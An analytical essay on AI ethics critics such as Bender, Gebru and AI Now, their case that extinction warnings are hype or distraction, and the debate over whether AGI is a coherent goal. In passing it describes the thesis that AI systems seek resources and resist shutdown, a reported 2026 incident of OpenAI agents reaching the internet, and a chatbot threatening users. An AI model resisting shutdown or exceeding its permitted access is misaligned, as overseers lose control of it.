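# The AI ethics critics' worldview: what it holds about AI risk, and how the evidence bears on it

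## Who the AI ethics critics are and what they believe

The AI ethics critics are scholars and advocates who study the social harms of artificial intelligence (AI) and who reject or downgrade extinction risk, the chance that AI kills all or nearly all people. The label doesn't cover everyone in AI ethics. Many people who work on fairness or privacy have no stated view on extinction, and others worry about it. The critics' usual opponents are AI safety researchers, who work on keeping advanced AI under control and take catastrophic outcomes seriously. Newcomers often assume that the two groups are the same. Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, recounts that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson thought so until 2022, when he took leave to work on safety at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and found that the two communities "despise each other".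 Häggström, a mathematician who leans to the safety side, considers the quip exaggerated but closer to the truth than one would like.

### People and institutions

Several of the best-known critics have worked together for years. Emily M. Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, writes about language models, the programs behind chatbots that produce text by predicting likely next words. She coined the phrase "stochastic parrot" for a system that recombines word patterns without reference to meaning. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, co-led Google's Ethical AI team with Margaret Mitchell and later founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR). *Timnit Gebru* (Satyanarayana, 2026), an interview for *Scientific American*, describes DAIR as an independent organisation that does "community-rooted" research on technology. Gebru also co-founded Black in AI, a nonprofit that supports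 Black people in the field. In September 2026 she received the Right Livelihood Award, a Swedish prize, for "challenging concentrated power in artificial intelligence" (Right Livelihood, *2026 Announcement*, 2026).

Alex Hanna, a sociologist, worked on the same Google team and is now DAIR's director of research. In *The AI Con* (2025), Bender and Hanna trace their collaboration to papers from 2020 and 2021 on the field's poor evaluation and data practices. Deborah Raji, a computer scientist who specialises in auditing deployed systems, led that work. Bender and Hanna now host the podcast *Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000*, which grew out of a group chat with Gebru and Mitchell.

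Kate Crawford, a scholar of the social effects of AI, co-founded the AI Now Institute with Meredith Whittaker, then at Google. AI Now is more involved in policy than DAIR is, and its staff comment on data centres, lobbying and climate pledges. In November 2026 its chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, gave remarks to *WIRED* that the institute's *Press* page summarises as distinguishing real safety concerns from "unsubstantiated extinction claims". The field's main academic meeting is the annual Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT), and some people use its name for the whole camp.

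### From the blind spot to the extinction statement

An early version of the critics' complaint appeared in *Nature* in October 2016. *There is a blind spot in AI research* (Crawford and Calo, 2016) warned that hospitals, courts and police forces were already using AI systems while nobody had an agreed method for assessing their lasting effects on people. Crawford and Calo's concern came out of four White House workshops on AI that they had helped to organise. In one of their examples, a program that predicted which patients would develop complications from pneumonia worked well in most situations but advised doctors to send asthma sufferers home. The hospital had always moved asthma patients straight to intensive care, so they rarely appeared in the records of people who needed further care, and the program learned to class them as low risk. An analyst had to know how the hospital worked,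 as well as how the software did, to catch the error. Crawford and Calo wanted such "social-systems analysis" at every stage, including the decision whether to build a system at all.

The early critics were milder than their successors. They granted that AI might reduce human prejudice, and they considered thought experiments, including those about machines taking over, valuable but too narrow. They objected that such scenarios had come to dominate public debate.

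The conflict with the companies intensified four years later. Bender, Gebru, Mitchell and others had written *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, which brought together criticisms of large language models, including their biased training data and effect on the climate. According to *You Are Not a Parrot* (Weil, 2023), Google approved the paper, then withdrew its approval and told its employees to take their names off. Gebru refused and lost her job in December 2020. Mitchell lost hers in February 2021. Both regard their removal as retaliation; Google maintained that Gebru had resigned. The paper came out at FAccT in March 2021, with Mitchell's name given as "Shmargaret Shmitchell". Many critics saw the affair itself as evidence for their views, since a company had removed the leaders of its own ethics team after a dispute over a critical paper.

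In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter that asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The letter, reproduced in Daily Nous' *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems* (2023), said governments should impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not stop. It cited the parrot paper, whose authors objected within days. Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research* quotes their response, which endorsed some of the recommendations, such as watermarks for synthetic media, but complained that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them. Axbom (2023) quotes their criticism of the institute as "longtermist", meaning that it gives great weight to people who may live in the far future, and as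 sympathetic to a vision of space colonies and trillions of digital people. Mitchell, by then at the AI company Hugging Face, said in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have."

A second appeal, published on 30 May 2023, listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority in a single sentence. Goudarzi (2023) counted more than 350 signatories, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks. Dylan Baker, an engineer at DAIR, called the statement "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm" in the Popular Science article *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same*. The editors of *Nature* soon made a similar argument. Price (2024) quotes their advice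 to stop talking about tomorrow's doomsday "when AI poses risks today" and criticises it at length in *Big bang, low bar*.

The same exchange took place again in September 2026, when the heads of the leading AI companies themselves called for a slowdown. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, objected that presenting the choice as one between apocalypse and redemption leaves out data centres and AI weapons.

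### The five beliefs

The AI ethics critics' worldview is a package of five beliefs that people tend to hold together, although one could hold some without the others. In *Views on AI aren't binary*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) list much of this package as a stereotype in public debate, and warn against taking it as a description of any one person. Fairness researchers, critical scholars, unions and civil rights groups differ over it.

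1. Present harms come first. Damage that systems already do, such as discrimination, wrongful accusation, exploited labour and pollution, has the stronger claim on attention and money. Bender and Hanna begin their book with p(doom), insiders' shorthand for someone's estimated probability of an AI catastrophe. Against it they set Robert Williams, whom Detroit police arrested in front of his two young daughters in January 2020 because a face recognition search had wrongly matched his licence photo to footage of a theft.

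2. Corporate power is the root problem. Harms "follow from the acts of people and corporations deploying automated systems", in the wording of DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots on the "AI pause" letter*. Gebru told Satyanarayana that AI research is "corporate-driven and sloppy", and that its funding needs to come from somewhere other than corporations or the military.

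3. AGI is neither near nor coherent. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a contested term for AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, denies that even the shorter phrase picks out a coherent set of technologies. In her account it began as a marketing term in a grant proposal of the 1950s, and people now apply it to chess programs, protein prediction, translation and face matching, which have little in common.

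4. Language models lack understanding and aims. They assemble likely sequences of words, so a chatbot that threatens its user wants nothing. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot produced such threats in 2023, Bender told Weil that people could respond as if a malevolent agent were present, or could ask why companies design technology that encourages them to imagine one.

5. Extinction warnings distract or advertise. The distraction claim is that attention to extinction risk takes attention, money or political will from present harms. The hype claim is that the warnings advertise AI's power and so serve the companies that sell it. Gebru made the second charge again in Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026): company heads market their products as superintelligent while lobbying to regulate themselves.

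In *What To Read To Stay Grounded Amidst AI Doomerism*, Bender, Hanna and Muldowney (2026) treat "doomers" and "boosters" as holding two versions of the same view, because both expect AI to become autonomous and powerful and both regard its development as inevitable. That argument links doubts about the technology to suspicion of the people who sell it, though the two are less closely connected than they appear.

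### Which beliefs support which

The critics' argument depends mostly on their doubt about AGI and their denial that language models have aims. Together, these beliefs make agency risk, the risk that an AI system pursues aims its makers or users did not want, look remote. If it is remote enough, money spent on preventing it is largely wasted, and the claim that it is a distraction becomes attractive. Whittaker has called extinction risk a "ghost story". Häggström agrees that resources should go elsewhere if it is one, but disputes that it is.

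Price argues that the worse a possible failure is, the more improbable it has to be before anyone may ignore it. As a crude ceiling on that probability for a technology that might threaten the species, Price uses the safety record of commercial aviation, roughly one serious accident in ten million flights. Someone who thinks the whole idea of AGI is confused might be that confident, but someone who only expects it to take a few more decades is nowhere near. Believing that AGI is not near is therefore a reason to put off worrying about it, but dismissing the risk requires believing that AGI is not a coherent idea, or something equally strong. Bender and Hanna would reject this reasoning because they think p(doom) figures are based on fantasy, not data. Price replies that doing nothing is also a choice, so risk managers often have to work with rough, contested expert judgements.

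Suspicion of corporate power supports the hype claim more directly. Companies gain when investors and legislators believe that their products are immensely powerful, which is a reason to discount what their executives say. It is a weaker reason to discount the danger, because a warning can be true even if it benefits the person who gives it, and some of those who warn have no product to sell. In Fight for the Future's *don't trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026), the campaign group's director, Evan Greer, distrusts nearly everything the "self-interested billionaires" say and still demands urgent regulation of a dangerous technology. In *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, Futrelle (2026) likewise urges readers of *The Nation*, a magazine of the American left, to be afraid and to regulate aggressively.

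A person can also doubt AGI without objecting to corporate power, as an investor might who sees chatbots as useful office software and trusts their makers to sell them responsibly. Nor do people who doubt superintelligence have to think AI is trivial. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the picture of AI as a separate, highly autonomous species, but they count electricity and the internet among their "normal" technologies. And if language models have no aims, that bears only on agency risk, since a person could still use one to help build a weapon.

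Someone can also give priority to present harms without sharing any of the technical doubts. They could think extinction has a real probability and still hold that the first duty is to people whom existing systems have already wronged. The distraction claim needs the extra premise that attention and money for AI's problems come from a more or less fixed pool. It is also independent of the hype claim, since a sincere scientist with nothing to sell can distract people, and a company can advertise without drawing attention away from anything.

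People who hold one of these beliefs tend to hold the others, probably in part because of their backgrounds. Bristow and colleagues trace the critics' side to work on algorithmic bias, critical theory and the social study of science. They trace the safety side largely to a community that formed around existential risk, a term that covers permanent loss of human control as well as extinction. People trained in the critics' tradition learn to ask who profits from a technology before they ask what it might one day do, and the events at Google gave several of them a personal reason to keep asking.

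### What safety researchers believe, and what a crux is

AI safety researchers start from different premises. In Häggström's outline, humans could build a machine far better than themselves at whatever it takes to gain control of the world, this may happen fairly soon, and the machine may have goals that conflict with human welfare unless its makers take great care. Two further theses support the last claim. High intelligence is compatible with almost any final goal, and almost any final goal gives a system reason to acquire resources and resist being switched off. On this view, AGI is a meaningful prospect, today's language models may be a route to it, and the root problem is at least partly technical, because nobody has a convincing plan for giving a superhuman system the right goals. The risk of extinction therefore deserves priority even at a modest probability, and warnings deserve consideration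 regardless of who profits from them. Few safety researchers deny present harms. Hinton, quoted by Häggström, ranks them below the threat from smarter machines but says that they "need to be confronted urgently". Bristow and colleagues also find that both sides suspect companies of not taking responsibility seriously and agree on many policy proposals.

Looking for cruxes helps sort out such a dispute. A crux is a point that would change a person's conclusion if they changed their mind about it. It is empirical if facts could settle it and normative if it depends on values.

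The claim that talk of extinction distracts from present harms depends on an empirical question, which is whether the total attention paid to AI is fixed. If it is, every headline about extinction takes attention away from work on discrimination. If alarm about extinction instead makes legislators and funders care more about AI in general, present harms may get some of the added attention. Häggström notes that the effect could go either way and that only evidence can settle the question. A critic who became convinced that present harms benefit would have to give up the distraction claim, but not the hype claim.

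A central moral disagreement is over whose interests should weigh most. Bristow and colleagues describe the safety agenda as mainly utilitarian, meaning it seeks to protect the greatest number of people, including future generations. They call the critics' agenda prioritarian or egalitarian because it gives special weight to those who already carry the heaviest burdens. Two people could agree on the probability of every outcome and still disagree about whether the next million dollars should go to research on controlling future systems or to legal help for people in Williams's position.

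## What the critics write about hype, money and extinction warnings

Bender said in KQED's *Beyond the AI Hype Machine*, a podcast interview from autumn 2025, that "doomerism is another kind of AI hype", because a system that could kill everybody would have to be very powerful.

### The argument step by step

Hanna and Bender made a fuller argument in *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, published in Scientific American in August 2023. They start from the critics' view that language models neither understand nor reason, so using one is like shaking an enormous Magic 8 Ball, the toy that answers questions at random. If that is right, a machine that goes rogue and destroys humanity is a fantasy, and the people who build these systems have no good evidence for fearing one. Hanna and Bender say these people talk as if they had such evidence, and cite the extinction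 statement of May 2023, Altman's remark to Congress that AI could go "quite wrong", and the voluntary commitments executives made to President Biden that summer, which they call "toothless". They describe such talk as a "maneuver" that directs regulators towards imaginary scenarios and away from wage theft, discrimination and surveillance.

Hanna and Bender also write that people outside the companies who repeat the warnings rely on "junk science" from corporate laboratories. They say outsiders can't reproduce this work and that its tests don't measure what they should. Their examples include a 155-page Microsoft paper that reported "sparks" of AGI in GPT-4, and OpenAI's claim that GPT-4 could solve problems absent from its training data, which nobody could check because the company wouldn't describe the data. The complaint about secrecy was fair and was a reason to want independent tests,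 but it didn't show that GPT-4 lacked the abilities.

*On the Very Real Dangers of the Artificial Intelligence Hype Machine*, an excerpt from Bender and Hanna's *The AI Con*, traces AI hype to the 1950s, when the founders of the field courted military funders. The founders stressed the contest with the Soviet Union and argued that people were simple enough for computers to match. Bender and Hanna write that today's promoters use the same methods but now mainly chase market valuations. Microsoft announced in January 2023 that it would invest $10 billion in OpenAI. In the second quarter of 2024, venture capitalists put $27.1 billion, nearly half of what they invested, into AI and machine learning companies. Bender says in UW Tech Policy Lab's *Science fiction AI is nowhere near reality* (2026) that when companies say "AI", they mean "venture capitalists, please give us money".

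These sums show that a reputation for powerful AI is worth a great deal, but not how much of that reputation comes from warnings, because the same companies were promising medical cures and higher productivity at the time. The excerpt's examples of harm don't involve extinction warnings. A Texas professor asked ChatGPT whether it had written a class's essays, believed the answer and gave every student an incomplete grade. A lawyer filed precedents in court that ChatGPT had invented. Both had trusted a promise of competence, and a warning about extinction might have made them more careful. The book has good evidence that overselling hurts people, but its claim that doom talk is a kind of overselling rests mostly on the logical point that "dangerous" implies "powerful".

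### AGI as a reason to spend

In its 2025 chapter on the mythology of AGI, the AI Now Institute says AGI has become "the argument to end all other arguments", a goal so vague and so large that it takes priority over any other use of the money. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, has dismissed the climate impact of data centres on the grounds that people are bad at coordinating and AGI has the best chance of solving the problem. Earlier sellers of technical fixes, by contrast, had to explain how the fixes would work. The promise of AGI also keeps investment flowing to the few companies that already control the data and computing power. AI Now compares AGI with the Strategic Computing Initiative, a 1980s programme on which the Reagan administration spent a billion dollars, partly out of fear of Japan, and which missed its own targets.

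According to AI Now, existential risk arguments "often have the same effect". It says they make flawed systems look all-powerful and encourage the idea of an arms race with China. It also says they produce a Streisand effect, in which warnings draw attention to the technology and lead people to adopt it. These causal claims can be true even if everyone who warns is honest, but AI Now doesn't compare what investors, officials or users did with what they would have done without the warnings.

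The chapter also relies on doubts about capability. It cites a survey published in March 2025 in which 76 percent of AI researchers thought scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce AGI. An argument that depends on such figures has to be revised as the systems change.

### TESCREAL

Marketing can't be the whole explanation if the people who warn believe what they say. Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres trace that belief to a group of movements they call TESCREAL, which stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. They coined the acronym while Torres was curating a series on modern eugenics, according to Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?* Transhumanists want technology to carry people beyond their biological limits, and extropians were an optimistic, largely libertarian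 branch of that movement. Singularitarians expect machine intelligence to improve itself explosively, while cosmists look forward to merging with machines and spreading through space. The rationalists here are an online community devoted to better reasoning, with a long-standing interest in AI. Effective altruists try to do as much good as possible with their money and time.

Gebru and Torres (2024) ask why so many researchers treat AGI as an obvious goal when engineers can test a system that has a specific job, but nobody can properly test an undefined one for safety. In the abstract, which the Center for Genetics and Society reproduces, they trace the values behind this goal to the twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics tradition and say that many of the eugenicists' prejudices remain. Jaiswal (2025), in a summary of the paper titled *The TESCREAL Bundle*, describes its evidence as the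 writings of the movements' leaders, reports about funding, and histories of eugenics. In this account, the hope of utopia and the fear of extinction come from the same circles. Torres makes that point on DAIR's page *The TESCREAL Bundle*, saying that doomers and accelerationists, who want AI as fast as possible, imagine nearly the same futures.

In *Against Contractionism*, published in Mindplex Magazine, the futurist David Wood calls TESCREAL a lazy concept. He argues that people who use it put a varied set of ideas under one label and then blame everyone under the label for the worst views of anyone there. Defenders reply that the thesis is about ideologies, not individuals. Globaia, in its guide to the paper, grants that not everyone associated with the bundle believes all of it, and that many people who work on AI don't know how close they are to it. This answers the charge of guilt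 by association, but if many of the people building AI have never held these views, the views explain less of what they build.

The history is also open to argument. Globaia dates the word "transhumanism" to 1957 and the movement to the late 1980s. Gebru and Torres can point out that the biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word, was a prominent eugenicist. Their opponents can reply that the movement began decades later and wanted individuals to choose their own enhancements, whereas the old eugenicists wanted governments to decide who had children. Gebru and Torres can answer that discriminatory attitudes outlasted the coercive methods, and a leader's writings are reasonable evidence of that leader's attitudes.

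The critics' remarks about hype, money and extinction warnings are poor evidence about whether AI is dangerous. In *AGI*, an episode of their podcast, Bender and Hanna (2025) say that the forecast *AI 2027* rests on "TESCREAL nonsense". The forecast describes a scenario in which AI research automates itself and humanity may die. To judge whether that scenario is plausible, a listener still has to examine its assumptions about computing power and automated research.

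### Hype that could be true

Most accounts treat hype as a kind of inaccuracy. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (2026), for instance, uses a definition in which hype misrepresents and inflates what AI can do. Bender and Hanna's remedy in *The AI Con* fits that view, since they want people to learn to spot hype and so make better decisions about automation.

*Deconstructing AI Hype*, an October 2026 paper by Green, Shreya Chowdhary and Justine Zhang of the University of Michigan, rejects both the diagnosis and the remedy. It defines hype as speculative stories, led by the industry, that portray AI as transformative, inevitable and urgently necessary. The researchers argue that hype does harm by entrenching the industry, as power and resources collect in a few companies, AI spreads rapidly from sector to sector, and the public loses its say over the technology's direction. They think this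 can happen whether or not the stories misdescribe AI. They therefore recommend contestation instead of literacy, and want people to undermine the legitimacy of those who spread hype and build enough collective power to pursue something else.

*Resisting AI Solutionism through Workplace Collective Action* (Zheng, Huber and colleagues, 2025) describes an example from the same university. Librarians, faculty, other staff and students have organised there since autumn 2024 and held a public workshop to question whether AI's use on campus was inevitable. Chowdhary and Zhang were among them.

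Others on the left had been moving the same way. In their 2025 essay *Deflating “Hype” Won’t Save Us*, Blix and Glimmer complained that critics who call doomerism advertising, or call AI a con, fall "woefully short" of understanding what is going on. The AI Now Institute's *A Roadmap for Action* advises campaigners to make AI a fight about power rather than progress, and to start from people's most urgent material conditions.

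The political argument then doesn't depend on any claim about capability. If a hospital replaces its triage nurses with software, a critic who objects to inaccuracy has to show that the software makes mistakes, and loses the argument if the next version doesn't. A critic who follows Green asks who chose the software, who profits from it, and whether the nurses and patients could have refused. Those questions still apply if the software works, and may be more pressing, because working software gives its owner more power.

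Critics who make this change set aside the question of what AI can do. They also give up their reason for calling extinction a fantasy, so they have to leave open whether that danger is real. Extinction warnings don't fit Green's definition of hype very well either, because a person who demands a halt agrees that AI is transformative but denies that it is inevitable or necessary. A campaign against the legitimacy of certain speakers, regardless of whether what they say is accurate, could discredit a true warning as easily as a false one.

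### What the critics said in autumn 2026

In November, Gebru restated the hype claim in an interview with the journalist Gil Durán, *The REAL danger of AI (w/Timnit Gebru)* (Duran, 2026). She interprets the executives' warnings as a coded message that if they, the good guys, control the machine god, we get utopia, and if we don't let them, we get an apocalypse. She connected this rhetoric with the approaching stock market listings of OpenAI and Anthropic and the defence contracts they want. She also said the companies were now using it "as an excuse not to IPO". Either explanation could be true, but if the same talk counts as salesmanship when a company plans to sell shares and as an excuse when it delays, it is hard to see what a company could do that would count against the hype claim.

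In the same interview, Gebru granted that some of the fear is genuine. She recalled asking Elon Musk in 2015, seven years before ChatGPT, why he worried more about AI than about climate change. He replied that climate change wouldn't kill everyone, but AI could. She compared such fears to billionaires' plans for bunkers, and attributed both to people too privileged to imagine any other threat to themselves.

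Bender and Hanna's recent output has the same mixture. Their September newsletter with Muldowney describes an industry subculture that "fervently believes" it is building a machine god. That month they recorded an episode of Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, *Manifesting the End of Tech Bro Manifestos* (2026), in which they look for the motives behind Altman's announcement that the Singularity had arrived and behind long posts about superhuman AI by Bill Gates and Mark Zuckerberg. An October episode, *My Tech Workers Have Unionized* (2026), is closer to Green's programme and covers workers who organise against layoffs and against AI tools that their bosses force on them. After the midterm elections, in *Don't Drink the BAAJA Blast* (2026), Bender and Hanna complained that leading Democrats were moving closer to the tech industry and to "AI safety" "grifters" even though voters had rejected AI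 boosters and data centres.

A movement can contain both fervent believers and grifters. The critics' texts are good evidence of what the critics think, but they can't establish which description fits Altman or anyone else. Altman's own posts show only what he chose to publish. Private messages or sworn testimony would be better evidence of motive.

### Who benefits and what is true

In *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?*, Luccioni and LaCroix (2026) give the newest academic version of the hype claim. They argue that proclaiming a technology can destroy civilisation certifies its power and therefore its market value. Such warnings may also help large companies obtain rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. They think even anti-AI protesters add to the hype when they treat "AI" as a single autonomous thing.

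Such talk can also hide who is responsible. In July 2026 AI agents developed by OpenAI reached the internet and searched for datasets on Hugging Face. Luccioni and LaCroix argue that calling the agents "rogue" made a security failure at OpenAI look like an unpredictable quirk of the software. They are right that the company should answer for the failure. But even if OpenAI is entirely to blame, the incident can still be a reason to worry about more capable agents.

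A simple calculation shows how much a self-interested warning should change anyone's mind. Suppose a reader puts the chance that advanced AI is catastrophically dangerous at 5 percent, and suppose that executives would issue the same warnings whether or not the danger existed. On hearing them, the reader should multiply the odds of danger by

P(warning | danger) / P(warning | no danger),

which in this case is 1. The estimate stays at 5 percent. The warning has told the reader nothing, which is what the critics say about it, but it hasn't made the danger any less likely. For that, executives would have to be more inclined to warn when there was no danger. One could try to argue this from the tobacco companies, which concealed the harm they knew about. The critics mostly rely instead on their view that language models can't understand or reason, and if that view is wrong the hype claim can't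 replace it.

Evidence that other people can check also counts for more than an interested party's word. If outsiders can repeat a company's safety test and get the same result, the company's motives for publishing it hardly matter. The accusation of marketing can still be persuasive. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026), a study of how people make sense of AI, identifies "marketing ploy" as a way of dismissing talk of powerful AI that resonates strongly, especially since the scandal over Theranos, a start-up that exaggerated its technology.

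### Warners with nothing to sell

Luccioni and LaCroix say that the main proponents of catastrophic risk are the chief executives, chief scientists and major investors of the leading laboratories, but their own introduction mentions open letters with thousands of researchers and policymakers among the signatories. In May 2026, Bender and Hanna dealt with a case that is especially awkward for this view, that of the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders, who doesn't run an AI company and wants to restrain the people who do. Sanders had held a panel on the existential threat of AI with Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute and the researcher David Krueger, among others. He said that the richest people in the world were building "a runaway train with no brakes", and asked why there had been no pause and no international treaty.

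In *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole (with Dr. Nathalie Maréchal)*, Bender and Hanna (2026) and their guest, a policy researcher, proposed several explanations for why Bernie Sanders and other progressives take extinction warnings seriously. Bender suspected that people like the idea of being the hero who saves humanity. Maréchal said progressives mistake effective altruists for allies because both oppose the pro-industry right. She added that effective altruists put a lot of money into congressional primaries, fellowships and think tanks, which encourages motivated reasoning. These are plausible reasons why an idea might spread in Washington. But when Maréchal asked around about Sanders himself, the only explanation she found was that at some point he became convinced. He may still be wrong, but showing that requires answering the arguments that convinced him.

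*Disclosure and dissolution* (2026) extends the charge of self-interest to safety researchers and to PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt, because they raise funds and build careers on the threat. They do, but Bender and Hanna also sell a book and podcast merchandise, and that is no reason to reject their account of wrongful arrests.

The image of doomers and boosters as two sides of one coin also fits poorly with the people who want the companies stopped. *The AI Con* describes both groups as believing that AI is powerful and inevitable, and as expecting the result to be "ultimately beneficial, if we play our cards right". Hanna told KQED that the doomers aren't against building AI. This description fits many safety researchers inside the laboratories, but not PauseAI, a senator who asks for a treaty, or Futrelle, who demanded aggressive regulation in a magazine that doesn't sell AI.

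Even if the warnings are sincere, critics can still object to their effects. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long doubted that language models lead to AGI, wants much more work on AI safety. In his 2026 essay *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, he assumes that the people who announced that AGI was near mostly had good intentions, but argues that they gave the companies free publicity and helped persuade the White House that language models were critical to the nation's survival. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, resisted the use of its AI for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, turned on the company and got a contract from OpenAI. Marcus thinks hype was "perhaps in part" the reason for Hegseth's aggression.

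The computer scientist Cal Newport, another sceptic, argued by contrast in *Is the AI Doom Fever Breaking?* (May 2026) that apocalyptic talk looked bad for the companies' business, and that executives were retreating from it because of planned share listings, worsening public opinion and more sceptical journalists. The retreat he describes is hard to explain if warnings raise a company's value before a share sale, but the executives' call for a slowdown in September would have hurt their business if warnings lower it. One test would be to compare the investments and government contracts that followed major warnings with those that followed ordinary product launches, but neither Marcus nor AI Now attempts it.

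## The argument that artificial general intelligence is not a coherent goal

Critics of AGI make four claims that people often treat as one: that AGI has no agreed definition, that nobody can measure it, that nobody can build it, and that nobody should try. Someone can accept one of these and reject the rest. For example, justice has no agreed definition either, but few people conclude that societies should stop pursuing it. The claims also have different implications for extinction risk. AGI poses no such risk if nobody can build it, but if it can be built and nobody can measure it, it could arrive before anyone noticed.

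*Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) makes most of this case without claiming that AGI is impossible. The position paper appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning, one of the field's main meetings, and its sixteen authors include Margaret Mitchell and two researchers at Google. It describes six "traps", or obstacles to choosing good research goals. All six exist elsewhere in AI research, but the paper argues that talk of AGI makes each one worse.

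### Definitions that disagree

An "illusion of consensus" arises when people use the same word and wrongly assume that they share an aim. The paper's appendix collects nineteen accounts of AGI and related ideas, and an imaginary product shows how much they differ. Suppose a company sells a program that does most office work well but has no body. OpenAI's 2018 definition is "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", so the program might qualify, depending on how much of the economy is physical. It would fail the test of Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, who wanted a machine that could enter an ordinary American home and make a cup of coffee. Mustafa Suleyman and Michael Bhaskar require an AI to perform every human cognitive skill better than the smartest humans, so a single weak skill would rule the program out. The AI researcher François Chollet looks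 at how efficiently a system picks up skills that nobody designed or trained it for, and a long list of office tasks wouldn't establish that. According to press reports from December 2024, OpenAI and Microsoft had also signed an agreement defining AGI as systems that can generate at least $100 billion in profits, which would make the program's status depend on how much profit it could generate.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues think disagreements over how to define artificial general intelligence are partly about values, and call failing to admit this "presuming value-neutrality". A definition based on economic value does not count unpaid work such as looking after a parent at home. A definition based on the smartest humans depends on some ranking of people by intelligence.

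Bender goes further in her 2026 encyclopedia article. She argues that attempts to define AI fail because they rely on human intelligence, which she regards as an ill-defined concept rooted in race science and in the idea that one number can represent a person's abilities. She is mainly criticizing "AI" rather than AGI, and her objection is stronger against some definitions than others. It applies to anyone who would give a machine an IQ score, but Wozniak's coffee test uses no such scale.

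Disagreement about what a word means doesn't make the concept incoherent. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues acknowledge this when they discuss privacy and fairness, which scholars also define in incompatible ways. They even think that arguments over the meaning of privacy are useful, because such arguments let the concept adapt to new technology. They object when people treat a contested goal as settled. This is a fair complaint about a contract or forecast that doesn't define AGI, and adding a definition would fix the problem.

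### Whether anyone can measure it

A vague goal also leads to poor experiments, a trap the paper calls "supercharging bad science". One problem is external validity, or whether a test measures the real-world thing its makers say it measures. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues object, for instance, to researchers who credited a model with "imagination" because it could link objects to a wider visual context, without asking whether this ability was related to human imagination. They also complain that machine learning papers present exploratory work as if it had confirmed a hypothesis. A team builds a system, finds out which tests it does well on, and writes as though it had predicted the result. If the hypothesis is that the system is a step towards AGI, almost any good score will seem to support it.

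Raji, Bender, Hanna and others had made a related complaint in 2021 about benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare systems. According to Bender's summary, researchers treated the size of ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled photographs, and the variety of tasks in SuperGLUE, a set of language tests, as stand-ins for generality. They then claimed general progress in "visual understanding" or "natural language understanding". But doing well on any list of tasks, however long, doesn't show that a system can do everything. Benchmark scores still have some value, because a system that keeps succeeding at tasks its makers didn't foresee gives some reason to expect that it will succeed at the next one.

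Bender separates three meanings of "generalisation". A system may work on data that its developers held back from training. An algorithm may be general-purpose, so that people can train it separately for many jobs. Or researchers may want a method that learns as flexibly as people do. She thinks only this last ambition does serious damage. In her view, it encourages the belief that data can represent everything in human experience. It also makes ill-founded tasks, such as detecting "criminality" from a photograph of a face, seem respectable because a program beats chance on a dataset that someone has labelled for "criminality".

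Her scheme has no obvious place for a single trained model that does many jobs. She writes that the technologies sold as AI are separate systems, each built for a purpose. That is true of a chess engine and a protein predictor, but one language model can now translate, write software and prove theorems. Such a model doesn't learn as flexibly as a person, but it is much more general than an algorithm that people retrain for each job.

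Gebru and Torres argue in their TESCREAL paper, in a passage that Blili-Hamelin and colleagues quote, that no one can test a product under "standard operating conditions" if its makers advertise it as a "universal algorithm for learning and acting in any environment". Engineers test a bridge for stated loads and winds, and researchers test a drug for a stated dose and group of patients. As a crude illustration of the difficulty, if twenty yes-or-no facts about the circumstances could each affect what a system does, there are 1,048,576 combinations, and ten thousand tests would cover less than one percent of them. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues use the term "generality debt" for the habit of relying on a tool's flexibility to put off such questions about testing, by analogy with the technical debt that programmers build up when they postpone repairs. They list eight meanings of "generality"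 in machine learning, and cite a finding that most papers don't define it even when it is central to their argument.

The scoping argument is good, and many safety researchers would accept it. No finite set of tests can show that a system will behave well everywhere, although tests can show that it is able to do something dangerous. If that is a reason not to trust a general-purpose system, it also supports taking seriously the people who worry about what such a system might do.

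### Attempts to grade it

Some researchers have responded to the complaints about definition and measurement by grading AI systems instead of asking whether they are AGI. In 2023, Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues proposed grading AI on two scales, modelled on the levels engineers use for self-driving cars. As Blili-Hamelin and colleagues describe the scheme, performance is how well a system does a task compared with people, and generality is the range of tasks on which it reaches a given standard. A chess engine scores very high on performance and very low on generality. Each level comes with measurements, new risks and a changed relationship between people and machines, so a regulator could write rules for a level without deciding whether systems at that level count as AGI.

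Blili-Hamelin and colleagues treat this as a serious reply. They grant that it arguably avoids the illusion of consensus, because Morris and colleagues separate disagreements about goals from disagreements about predictions and risks. They also concede that they can't rule out better definitions in future. Somebody still has to choose the tasks and standards, but the same is true of school examinations and driving tests.

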